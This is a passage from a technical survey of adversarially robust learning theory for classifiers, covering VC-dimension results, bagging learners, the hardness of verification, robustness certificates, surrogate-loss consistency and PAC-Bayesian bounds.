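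*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) states the theorem for general losses, replacing v with the VC dimension of the losses. (PAC means "probably approximately correct", the name for this kind of guarantee.) At γ = 0, each classifier's robust loss on an example is either 0 or 1. If these losses have finite VC dimension, it is enough to pick the classifier with the lowest robust error on the training sample, a method called robust empirical risk minimization (RERM). But their VC dimension might be infinite even when v is finite, because a ball contains infinitely many points and Sauer's lemma only bounds the number of labellings of finite sets.

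### Linear classifiers keep their dimension

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018) proved in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries* that the robust losses of linear classifiers under any ℓp ball have VC dimension d + 1, the same as without an adversary.

The upper bound has a short proof. Scale f(x) = w·x + b so that the dual norm of w is 1. An input then passes the robust test exactly when y f(x) > ε. For n labelled inputs, write down the list of margins y₁f(x₁), …, yₙf(xₙ). As w and b vary, these lists stay inside a linear subspace of dimension at most d + 1. If n is larger than d + 1, some nonzero vector u is orthogonal to the subspace, and one can choose its sign so that its entries add up to at least zero. Now suppose a classifier passed exactly the inputs where uᵢ is positive. Every product uᵢ(yᵢf(xᵢ) − ε) would be at least zero and some would be positive, so their sum would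 be positive. Orthogonality, however, gives

$$\sum_i u_i\,\big(y_i f(x_i) - \varepsilon\big) = -\varepsilon \sum_i u_i \le 0$$

No classifier produces that pattern of passes and failures, so the robust losses can't shatter more than d + 1 examples.

The theorem covers every closed, convex, symmetric set of perturbations, and some of these sets lower the dimension. For example, if an adversary can change ten particular pixels of a 784-pixel image without limit, the dimension drops from 785 to 775, because a robust classifier can't depend on those pixels.

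Schmidt and colleagues had left the linear case open. The answer doesn't conflict with their Gaussian model, in which robust learning takes more data. In 10,000 dimensions, the VC guarantee requires on the order of 10,001/β samples with or without an adversary, because it must hold for the worst distribution. The Gaussian example in that dimension needed only a few training points in either case.

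For other classes, the VC dimension does grow when the loss is robust. Cullina and colleagues give the example of classifiers on the d-dimensional integer grid that predict +1 at a single point and −1 everywhere else. Their VC dimension is 1, since none of them predicts +1 at two points. Under an ℓ∞ ball of radius 1, the VC dimension of the robust losses is at least d. It is still finite for a fixed d, so RERM works here but needs more data.

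### A limited number of perturbations

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022) studied an adversary with at most k possible changes to each input in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*. Their early bound on the sample size grew as k log k, and a later one grows only as log k. The logarithm comes from Sauer's lemma. If the class has VC dimension v, it produces at most (enk/v)^v labellings of the nk or fewer points that n inputs can become. Those labellings determine all the robust losses, so the losses can shatter n examples only if 2ⁿ ≤ (enk/v)^v, which limits n to the order of v log k.

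This result doesn't cover continuous norm balls, because they contain infinitely many points, but it does apply, at least formally, to images with 8-bit pixels. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 allows up to 17 values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so k is about 17³⁰⁷² and its base-2 logarithm is about 12,600. For linear classifiers, the argument then gives an upper bound of about 39 million on the dimension, when the true dimension is at most 3,073. The bound is this loose because the argument counts perturbations and ignores any structure in the class and the ball.

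### A class that defeats every learner confined to it

Without such structure, the dimension can grow without limit, even for ordinary balls. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, prove this with a class of VC dimension 1. Choose m inputs whose balls don't overlap and give them all the label +1. For every subset of these inputs, define a classifier that predicts +1 everywhere except at one point in each ball of the subset. No two classifiers share any of these error points, and none of the error points is the centre of a ball. For m = 2 there are four classifiers:

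| Classifier | Error point in ball 1 | Error point in ball 2 | Robust errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | – | – | none |
| h₂ | a | – | input 1 |
| h₃ | – | b | input 2 |
| h₄ | c | d | both |

The last column contains every combination of robust errors, and the same holds for any m, so the robust losses shatter all m inputs. But the classifiers can't shatter even two points. If the two are error points of the same classifier, like c and d, every classifier gives them the same label. If they are error points of different classifiers, like a and d, no classifier labels both −1. Every classifier labels a point +1 if it isn't an error point of any classifier.

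To turn this into a failure of learning, take 300 such inputs and keep only the classifiers that have errors in exactly 100 of the balls. Let the data be uniform over 200 of the inputs, picked at random. One classifier in the class has zero robust error on these data, because its errors are all in the other 100 balls. A learner given 100 examples can avoid errors in the balls around them, but it must still pick a classifier with errors in 100 balls, and the examples don't show which of the other inputs belong to the data. The robust error of the classifier it picks is therefore at least 25% on average. Its clean error is zero, and so is its robust training error under RERM.

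The same argument works with 3m inputs and m examples for any m. Montasser and colleagues then combine the constructions for all m into a single class, still of VC dimension 1, on which every proper learner, meaning one that must output a member of the class, fails at every sample size. The proof works for balls of a fixed radius under a metric on ℝᵈ, including ordinary norm balls, but it uses infinitely many separate balls and infinitely many points within each. With 8-bit images and the CIFAR-10 radius, the balls have no unused error points left once the sample reaches about 4,500, so this particular construction would not make RERM fail on 50,000 images.

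### Voting outside the class

In the 300-input example, the classifier that always predicts +1 would have no robust errors, but it isn't in the class. A learner can still do just as well by taking a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class. At most one of them errs at any given point, so the majority is correct throughout every ball.

Montasser and colleagues prove that voting works for every class of finite VC dimension and every choice of perturbation sets, norm balls included. Suppose first that some classifier in the class has zero robust error. Their learner has five steps:

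1. Run RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, of order v. This gives a long but finite list of classifiers.
2. Take all the points in all the training balls, each with the label of its centre. Points that every classifier on the list treats identically are interchangeable, so keep one from each group. Finitely many remain.
3. For any weighting of the remaining points, find a classifier on the list with weighted error below 1/3. One always exists. By the classical theorem, a few points of order v can be chosen so that any classifier in the class that is right on them has weighted error below 1/3. Each chosen point lies in the ball of some training example, and RERM run on those examples is right on their whole balls.
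4. Repeat step 3, each time raising the weight of the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. This is boosting, a standard way of combining weak classifiers. After enough rounds, at least 5/9 of the chosen classifiers are right at every remaining point, and therefore at every point in every training ball.
5. Thin out the vote by keeping a small random selection of the classifiers. The majority stays correct everywhere if the selection is large enough.

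The size needed in step 5 is on the order of the dual VC dimension v*, which is the size of the largest set of classifiers on which the input points produce every combination of predictions. For linear classifiers, v* is of the same order as v, but in general it can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1.

The final vote is correct on all the training balls, but so was RERM in the failing example. What makes the vote generalize is that a small number s of the training examples, of order v·v*, determines it completely. The remaining examples then serve as a test set that the vote has passed without a mistake. With probability at least 1 − δ, the robust error is at most

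$$\frac{s \ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n - s}$$

For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 2.2% if s = 100 and 22% if s = 1,000. It gives a sample size of order v·v*/β, or v·v*/β² when no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, up to logarithmic factors in both cases. The learner is too slow to use in practice because it calls RERM about n^v times. The theorem also extends to more than two classes if v is replaced by a related quantity called the graph dimension.

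### How much data the best learner needs

A finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. If the adversary can turn any input into any other, only a classifier that gives every input the same label can be robust. If one of the two constant classifiers is perfect, a single labeled example is enough to identify it, even when the class contains every possible classifier and its VC dimension is infinite.

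An exact criterion therefore has to involve the perturbation sets as well as the class. A natural candidate is the largest number of inputs for which the class can realize every combination of labels while keeping the label constant across each input's ball. Montasser and colleagues showed that this number must be finite for robust learning to be possible, but they also built a class that can't be learned robustly even though its number is zero.

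Three years later, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) found a criterion that works. *Adversarially Robust Learning* represents the problem as a graph. Each node is a labelled sample that some classifier in the class gets right throughout every ball. An edge joins two samples that are identical except for one example, where the labels differ and the two balls share a point. Whatever a learner predicts at the shared point, it is wrong for one of the two samples, so a learner amounts to choosing a direction for every edge. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) proves that any learner's error rate limits how many errors the best choice of directions forces on a single sample. Following the best directions therefore gives a near-optimal learner, and the graph yields a dimension that is finite exactly when robust learning is possible. The 2022 paper also shows that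 the boosting learner of 2019 can be far from optimal.

The new dimension is hard to compute, and for some years nobody knew how it compared with v. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* relaxed the goal by testing the learner at one radius and comparing it with the best classifier at a slightly larger one. This brought the sample size close to linear in v, but it still grew with the input dimension.

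Two independent proofs removed the exponential term in 2026. In August, Montasser (2026) proved in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* that a sample of order v/β suffices when the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. In September, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved the same result in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, and showed that a sample of order v/β² suffices in the general case. These rates are also optimal for ordinary learning, and they hold for every choice of perturbation sets. For v = 10, the old product v·v* could be as large as 20,470.

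Both learners use bagging, which trains the same method on many random parts of the sample and combines the results by vote. In Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, each part includes each training example with probability 1/2, and RERM runs on each part. In their proof, they leave out one example at a time and count the number q of left-out examples on which the vote trained on the remaining data makes a robust error.

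For each of these q examples, fix one point in its ball where the vote is wrong. At least half of the classifiers trained without the example must be wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all the classifiers. It follows that at least one part in 16 gives a classifier that errs at q/5 or more of the fixed points. By Sauer's lemma, only (eq/v)^v patterns of errors are possible on q points, so many parts must share the same pattern. But a part that contains an example never errs in that example's ball. All the parts with the shared pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all parts do that. Comparing the two counts gives

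$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^{v}$$

which forces q ≤ 60v. The expected robust error is then at most 60v/n, or 1.2% for v = 10 and n = 50,000. A further vote, over classifiers trained on different initial stretches of the sample, makes the guarantee hold with high probability.

The proof fixes one bad point per ball and counts the classifiers that err there, so it never has to control a whole ball. With RERM alone, the bad point depends on the classifier. Every classifier in the failing class can therefore have errors in many balls, even though almost none of them err at any particular point.

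A random selection of parts is enough, but the number of RERM runs is still of order v*. Montasser proves that this is unavoidable for learners that can access the class only by calling RERM. For any such learner that makes fewer than v* calls, there is a problem on which its robust error exceeds 20% with probability at least one third, however large the sample. The proof uses specially built perturbation sets, so it doesn't show that norm balls require as many calls. In ordinary learning, a majority vote over three runs on separate data is enough for an optimal learner.

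### What this means for adversarial training

Adversarial training is an approximate form of RERM within one network architecture. The failing class shows that low robust training error doesn't guarantee robustness on new data, even when the architecture contains a perfectly robust classifier and has a small VC dimension. That class is artificial, and linear classifiers under norm balls don't fail this way. The large gaps on CIFAR-10 look like this kind of failure, but Montasser and colleagues left open whether any neural network class of practical interest fails this way, and the 2026 papers don't settle it.

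Some classes also allow a proper learner. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove this for classes where, given any collection of classifiers from the class, some member agrees with the majority vote wherever the majority is large enough. The failing class has no such member, because its majorities predict +1 throughout the balls and none of its classifiers does. A large enough network can compute the majority vote of several smaller ones, so for neural networks, leaving the class may only mean using a larger architecture. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks reached lower robust test error, although many other things change with width.

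The 2026 bounds guarantee little for such networks. The VC dimension of a standard network is typically at least of the order of its number of weights, often millions, so 60v/n is far above 1 for 50,000 images. Voting also helps only to the extent that the members err at different points, and the adversarial examples of Szegedy and colleagues sometimes fooled several networks at once. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest bagging adversarially trained networks as a possible remedy for robust overfitting but report no experiments.

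## Attacks, certificates and surrogate losses

The learners in the previous section all call RERM, which needs the exact robust error of each classifier on the training sample. The bound of Yin and colleagues needs a similar quantity, since its first term is the robust margin loss on that sample. These quantities can be computed with a formula for linear classifiers, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute them for neural networks, so researchers substitute a value that may be too low or one that may be too high.

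### Why the exact value is hard to compute

Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units. A ReLU takes a weighted sum t of its inputs and outputs max{0, t}. It is active when it passes t on and inactive when it outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, the network is linear, so a linear program can find the smallest margin among the points of an ℓ∞ ball that produce that pattern. Computers solve linear programs quickly, but N units can have up to 2^N patterns.

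*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so an algorithm that was fast in every case would also solve thousands of other problems for which decades of work have found no fast algorithm. (The proof did not show that a misclassified point, if there is one, has a short description. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) supplied that step.) The solver was tested on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, which allow up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, patterns of active and inactive ReLUs. The solver can ignore many of the ReLUs, but according to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), verifying such a network on a single input can still take a few hours. These networks have five inputs, whereas a CIFAR-10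 image has 3,072.

*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness by encoding logic puzzles in the corners of a cube, and a simplified version shows the idea. In the problem 3-SAT, a formula consists of clauses such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Give each variable an input coordinate, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The ℓ∞ ball of radius 1/2 around (1/2, …, 1/2) is then the cube whose corners are the assignments. For a clause c, let s_c(x) be the sum of its three entries, where a variable that should be true contributes x_i and one that should be false contributes 1 − x_i. Now build a network with the margin

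$$M(x) = \sum_{c} \max\{0,\, 1 - s_c(x)\} + \sum_{i=1}^d \big(1 - |2x_i - 1|\big)$$

One hidden layer of ReLUs can compute this margin. No term is negative inside the cube, and the margin is zero only at a corner that satisfies every clause. At the input, which is the centre of the cube, the margin is d, so the network classifies the input correctly by a wide margin. Since a zero margin counts as an error, the input fails the robust test exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast algorithm for computing the robust error of such networks would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

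Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, proved that verification over boxes, which include ℓ∞ balls, is NP-complete even for ReLU networks with four inputs and four units per layer, if the depth can grow. Approximation is also hard, at least for ℓ1 balls. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find the distance to the closest error within a factor of about ln N, where N is the number of units. For 10,000 units, that factor is about 9. These are worst-case results, and trained networks can be easier. On small trained networks, Weng and colleagues' fast method gave guaranteed distances within a factor of two or three of the exact ones.

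### Values that are too low and values that are too high

An attack can miss errors but never invents any. A certificate counts an input as safe only if it has a proof, so it can raise false alarms but never misses an error. On the training sample, therefore,

$$\widehat R^{\,\text{attack}}_\gamma(f) \;\le\; \widehat R_\gamma(f) \;\le\; \widehat R^{\,\text{certified}}_\gamma(f)$$

Suppose the true robust margin loss on the sample is 10%, an attack finds a loss of 4%, a certificate proves the loss is at most 18%, and the other terms of a generalization bound add 5 percentage points. The theorem then guarantees a robust error of at most 15% on new data. Using the certificate's value gives a bound of 23%, which is weaker but still true. Using the attack's value gives 9%, but the true error could be 12% without contradicting the theorem. A bound computed from attack results is therefore only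 an estimate, however strong the attack is.

### The Lipschitz certificate

The simplest certificate limits how fast the scores can change. A network has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of κ if moving the input by a Euclidean distance ε moves the vector of scores by at most κε. The margin over a rival class is the difference of two scores. If the score vector moves by v, this difference falls by at most √2 times the length of v, with the largest fall when the true class loses exactly as much as the rival gains. Hence

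$$RM(x,y) \ge M(x,y) - \sqrt{2}\,\kappa\,\varepsilon$$

With κ = 1, a margin of 0.5 and ε = 36/255 ≈ 0.141, the robust margin is at least 0.5 − √2 · 0.141 ≈ 0.30, so the input passes the robust test at any γ below 0.30, including γ = 0. The prediction can't change within a distance of 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, or about 90/255. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) give the same certificate for other norms. If the Lipschitz constant is defined with the ℓ∞ norm on both inputs and scores, the factor √2 becomes 2.

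This is the first section's steepness condition with Λ = √2κ, so it also bounds the robust loss by a standard margin loss:

$$R_\gamma(f) \le L_{\gamma + \sqrt{2}\kappa\varepsilon}(f)$$

Raising the threshold by √2κε therefore turns any clean margin bound into a bound on robust error. This is useful only when κ is known and small.

An easy upper limit on κ is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector, and a ReLU never increases distances. The product can be far larger than κ. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. Both of its weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. Ten such networks in a row still compute x, but the product is 1,024. Weng and colleagues found that for deep networks, the distances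 certified this way were often close to zero.

Other researchers design the network so that the product is small. If every weight matrix is orthogonal, and so preserves lengths, κ is at most 1 at any depth. Training then has to produce large margins without scaling up the last layer, which would break the constraint. Brau and colleagues describe a hinge loss that encourages this by penalizing any margin below √2ε. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks of this kind with one to two billion parameters and reported certified accuracy on ImageNet up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz networks at ε = 1. Standard attention layers, the core of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional networks.

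### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) suits ℓ∞ balls. It starts with the interval of values that each input coordinate can take and computes an interval for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints c and half-widths r, the weighted sums have

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each interval gives the inputs of the next layer. At the output, every score f_k has a lower end and an upper end, and

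$$RM(x,y) \ge \min_{j \ne y} \big(\underline{f}_y - \overline{f}_j\big)$$

In the first layer, r' is ε times the ℓ1 norm of a unit's weights, the same dual norm that gave the exact robust margin of a linear classifier. The first-layer intervals are exact for each unit separately, but in later layers IBP does not account for how all the units depend on the same input.

Suppose a network has one input x and scores ReLU(x + 1) for the true class and ReLU(x) for the other. At x = 0 the margin is 1. With ε = 0.6, the first score ranges from 0.4 to 1.6 and the second from 0 to 0.6, so IBP can only guarantee a margin of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. But the first score is 0.4 only at x = −0.6, where the second is 0. The true robust margin is 0.4, so the input is safe even though IBP fails to certify it. The Lipschitz certificate also happens to give −0.2, because κ = √2 here. Bounding the slope of the margin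 directly works better in this example. The slope is never above 1, so this bound gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, which equals the true robust margin.

The same computation can serve as a training loss. Putting the guaranteed margins into cross-entropy gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, and minimizing this bound produces networks that are easier to certify. Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds often gives worse results. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to discontinuities in the tighter bounds, which make them harder to optimize.

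### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the network with a vote. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the input many times and predicts the class that the network chooses most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard certificate in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. If the winning class has probability at least p₁ under the noise and every other class has at most p₂, the vote can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

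$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\Big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p₂ = 1 − p₁, this is σΦ⁻¹(p₁). For σ = 0.25, a class that wins 90% of the votes is safe within 0.32, and one that wins 99% is safe within 0.58.

The proof for two classes uses the worst case. Among all networks that give the winning class probability p₁ at x, the one most vulnerable to a shift δ has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. For this network, the shift reduces the winning class's vote share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). The proof doesn't depend on the network's internal structure, so it applies to any architecture, including transformers.

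The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network. It is also probabilistic, because p₁ has to be estimated by sampling. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 noisy copies of an image to the same class, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p₁ is at least 0.99993, which limits the radius to 3.8σ. Certifying 50,000 training images at that confidence level could produce up to 50 wrong certificates on average. Covering an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, so with the 3.8σ limit, σ would have to be at least 0.46, almost half the range of a pixel.

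On a new image, each of these methods certifies that the prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on what certificates contribute to security, adds that an image can receive a certificate even if an adversary has already altered it. Neither problem affects the robust margin loss on a labelled sample, because there the certificate concerns the margin of the true class around the original image.

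### How far apart the two values are

Certificates establish almost nothing for networks trained only against attacks. Melis and colleagues trained teacher networks with PGD, then trained student networks on a mixture of the IBP loss and a loss that rewards matching the teacher's outputs under attack. They measured attacked accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They measured certified accuracy with a verifier much stronger than IBP, which splits the problem into cases until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

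| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | teacher | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | student | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
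| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.78% | 33.16% | about 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | student | 40.06% | 31.14% | 28.19% |

The true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns. That range is at most 3.3 points wide for the students, but for the CIFAR-10 teacher at 8/255 it runs from about 0% to 42%. The zeros are rough estimates, because Melis and colleagues tried only the first ten images for each teacher, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, and verified none of them. Ten failures out of ten would not be very surprising even if the verifier could succeed on a fifth of the images. The failures also don't show that the teachers are fragile. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) notes that exact verification runs much more slowly on normally trained networks than on those trained to be certifiable.

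Making a network certifiable lowers its clean accuracy, by almost 20 points for the student at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. A network with an architecture built for ℓ∞ certificates did better in that setting, with 40.39% certified and 54.84% clean accuracy.

Attacks and certificates can also rank networks differently. In a comparison on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student network from a rival method had higher accuracy under attack (69.97% versus 68.38%) but lower certified accuracy (59.80% versus 65.20%). These figures don't establish which of the two is more robust.

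### Whether a surrogate loss leads to the right classifier

Even if a computer could find the worst point in every ball, training would still minimize a surrogate loss rather than the robust error. In theory, with enough data and no restriction on the classifier, minimizing the hinge loss or cross-entropy also minimizes the ordinary error, a property called consistency. These losses can fail to be consistent for robust error.

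Suppose there are only two inputs, −0.1 with label −1 and 0.1 with label +1, each with probability one half, and that ε = 0.2. Both balls contain 0, so every classifier fails on at least one input, and the lowest possible robust error is 50%. Compare two score functions:

| Score function | Clean error | Robust error | Worst-case hinge loss | Worst-case ramp loss, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 everywhere | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
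| 0.01 for x ≥ 0, −0.01 for x < 0 | 0% | 100% | 1.01 | 1 |

No function has a worst-case hinge loss below 1. The adversary can move both inputs to 0, so the worst-case average loss is at least (φ(f(0)) + φ(−f(0)))/2, which by convexity is at least φ(0) = 1. Replacing 0.01 in the second function with smaller and smaller values brings its hinge loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while its robust error stays at 100%. The same happens with any convex loss that falls as the margin rises. Where the labels conflict, scores near zero keep a convex loss low, but an adversary can easily change their sign.

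Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) gave the first negative result in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, proving that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers. This means that minimizing a convex loss at each input separately may not minimize the robust error there. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) extended this result to nonlinear classes in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They also found that calibration does not guarantee consistency in the robust setting, although it does in the ordinary one. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022) ruled out convex losses for unrestricted classifiers in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*.

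All of these results require a distribution on which no available classifier is perfectly robust. The hinge loss is never below the error, so if training can drive the worst-case hinge loss to zero, the robust error goes to zero too. Yang and colleagues found no overlapping balls of different classes on CIFAR-10 at the usual radius, so the example above may not describe that dataset. It is more likely to apply where labels are noisy or ε is large.

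Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, settled which losses work for unrestricted two-class classifiers. A continuous loss φ that never rises with the margin and tends to zero is consistent for robust error exactly when

$$\inf_t\; \tfrac12\big(\phi(t) + \phi(-t)\big) < \phi(0)$$

The condition requires that, where the two labels are equally likely, committing to one of them gives a lower expected loss than a score of zero. Convex losses fail because the two sides of the inequality are equal. The sigmoid loss 1/(1 + eᵗ) isn't convex, but it also fails, since both sides are 1/2. The ramp loss, which this literature calls the ρ-margin loss, satisfies the condition, with 1/2 on the left and 1 on the right.

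For the ramp loss, a short argument gives a bound as well. Let S(f) be the expected worst-case ramp loss, and take any class of continuous classifiers that stays the same when the scores are multiplied by a positive number, as networks with an unrestricted last layer do. The robust error is never above S(f). Multiplying the scores of any f by a large enough number pushes nearly all its positive robust margins above γ, so S comes as close as we like to the robust error of f. The two minima over the class are therefore equal, and

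$$R_0(f) - \inf_g R_0(g) \;\le\; S(f) - \inf_g S(g)$$

A classifier within 0.02 of the lowest ramp loss is within 2 points of the lowest robust error in its class.

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* calls inequalities of this type H-consistency bounds, where H is the class. They apply to classifiers that only approximately minimize the surrogate, whereas consistency describes only a limit. The dissertation proves such bounds for the ramp loss over linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer. It also shows that no useful bound exists for worst-case convex losses or the worst-case sigmoid loss over most classes used in practice. The general bounds contain extra terms called minimizability gaps, which measure the additional error that arises because a single classifier must handle all inputs. In the two-point example, some classifier is robust at each input separately but none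 is robust at both, so the gap for the robust error is 0.5.

A serious drawback of the ramp loss is that it is flat for all negative margins, so misclassified points provide no gradient for correcting them. The dissertation therefore proposes smooth adversarial losses, which add an ordinary loss at the input to a penalty on how far the score differences can change within the ball. These resemble TRADES but have H-consistency bounds. In the dissertation's experiments, they beat TRADES in clean and robust accuracy. The robust figures come from PGD and AutoAttack, so they may be too high, and training still relies on an attack to find the largest change.

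Giving up exact consistency can be reasonable. Let OPT be the lowest achievable robust error. For linear classifiers and ℓ2 balls, Zou and colleagues obtained their √OPT guarantee with a convex loss and improved it to order OPT with a sigmoid-shaped loss. If OPT is 1%, these orders are 10% and 1%, before constants and logarithmic factors. The improved guarantee doesn't contradict the failure of the sigmoid loss above, because they assume a well-behaved distribution and allow a constant factor.

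### Averages over the ball and randomized networks

Another way to avoid the hard maximization is to change the quantity that the bound controls. Two groups did this with PAC-Bayesian bounds, which apply to a classifier drawn at random from a distribution over weights. The complexity term in these bounds measures how much that distribution differs from one fixed before training.

*A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot and colleagues, 2021) replaces the worst point in the ball with randomly sampled perturbations. One version of its loss averages the error over the samples, and another counts an input as wrong if any of a fixed number of samples fools the classifier. Both are easy to compute, so the training term does not depend on an attack succeeding. However, they can miss the worst case, since random samples rarely hit a small region where the classifier is wrong.

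A linear classifier shows how much milder random perturbations are than the worst case. Suppose it gives all 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image weights of equal size. A point drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε changes the margin with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3, while the worst point lowers it by ε‖w‖₁. The worst change is therefore √(3 · 3,072) = 96 standard deviations, far beyond what sampling could find. Sampling near the output of an attack makes the test harder but leaves the rest of the ball unchecked. In *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, Khazem (2026) trains networks to keep their predictions stable under noise and blur, but acknowledges that stability on sampled perturbations doesn't imply a small worst-case Lipschitz constant.

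Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues (2024) bounded the error at the worst point in the norm ball, but for networks with random weights. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* combines a PAC-Bayesian bound with randomized smoothing. Smoothing certifies each training image, and the PAC-Bayesian theorem extends the result to new images. They report the first non-vacuous bounds on robust error for neural networks, meaning bounds below 100%, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The guarantee applies to ℓ2 balls and doesn't carry over to networks with fixed weights.

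A certificate and some unused images can give an informative bound on a fixed network's robust error more directly. With 10,000 held-out images, the true share of inputs the certification method can certify is, with 95% confidence, at most 1.2 points below the measured share. The CIFAR-10 student of Melis and colleagues was certified on 35.84% of such images at 8/255, so its robust error would be at most 65.4%. The limit would be 36.1% at 2/255, and 7.2% for the MNIST student at 0.3. These limits hold only if nobody used the images to choose the training settings. They contain no complexity term and do not explain why one network generalizes better than another. The bound of Mustafa and colleagues needs no held-out images, because its guarantee for new data comes from the training sample alone.

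## PAC-Bayesian bounds: from a single attack to the whole ball

The PAC-Bayesian bounds in the previous section apply to networks with random weights. In 2017, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro bounded the ordinary error of a fixed network by adding random noise to its weights only in the proof. Xiao and colleagues extended this method to the robust error in 2023. An earlier extension covered only particular attacks and needed a strong assumption about the network.

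### Noise in the weights

Let w be the trained weights and u random noise added to them. The analyst chooses a distribution P over weights, called the prior, before seeing the data. The PAC-Bayes theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every w satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[L_0(f_{w+u})\big] \le \mathbb{E}_u\big[\widehat L_0(f_{w+u})\big] + 2\sqrt{\frac{2\big(\mathrm{KL}(w+u\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\big)}{n-1}}$$

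The KL divergence measures how much the distribution of the noisy weights differs from the prior. If the prior P and the noise u are both Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ in every weight, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. More noise gives a smaller complexity term, but too much makes the noisy network behave differently from the fixed one, so the proof uses the largest σ that barely changes the margins.

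To find it, Neyshabur and colleagues follow the noise through the network. Let W_l be the weight matrix of layer l and U_l the noise added to it. If the spectral norm of each U_l is at most 1/L times that of W_l, a ReLU network with L layers satisfies

$$\|f_{w+u}(x)-f_w(x)\|_2 \le e\,\|x\|_2 \Big(\prod_{l=1}^L \|W_l\|_2\Big)\sum_{l=1}^L \frac{\|U_l\|_2}{\|W_l\|_2}$$

At each layer, the noisy matrix multiplies the error from the earlier layers by at most (1 + 1/L)‖W_l‖₂. The noise U_l adds a new error of at most ‖U_l‖₂ times the length of the signal that reaches the layer. Over L layers, the factors 1 + 1/L multiply to less than e.

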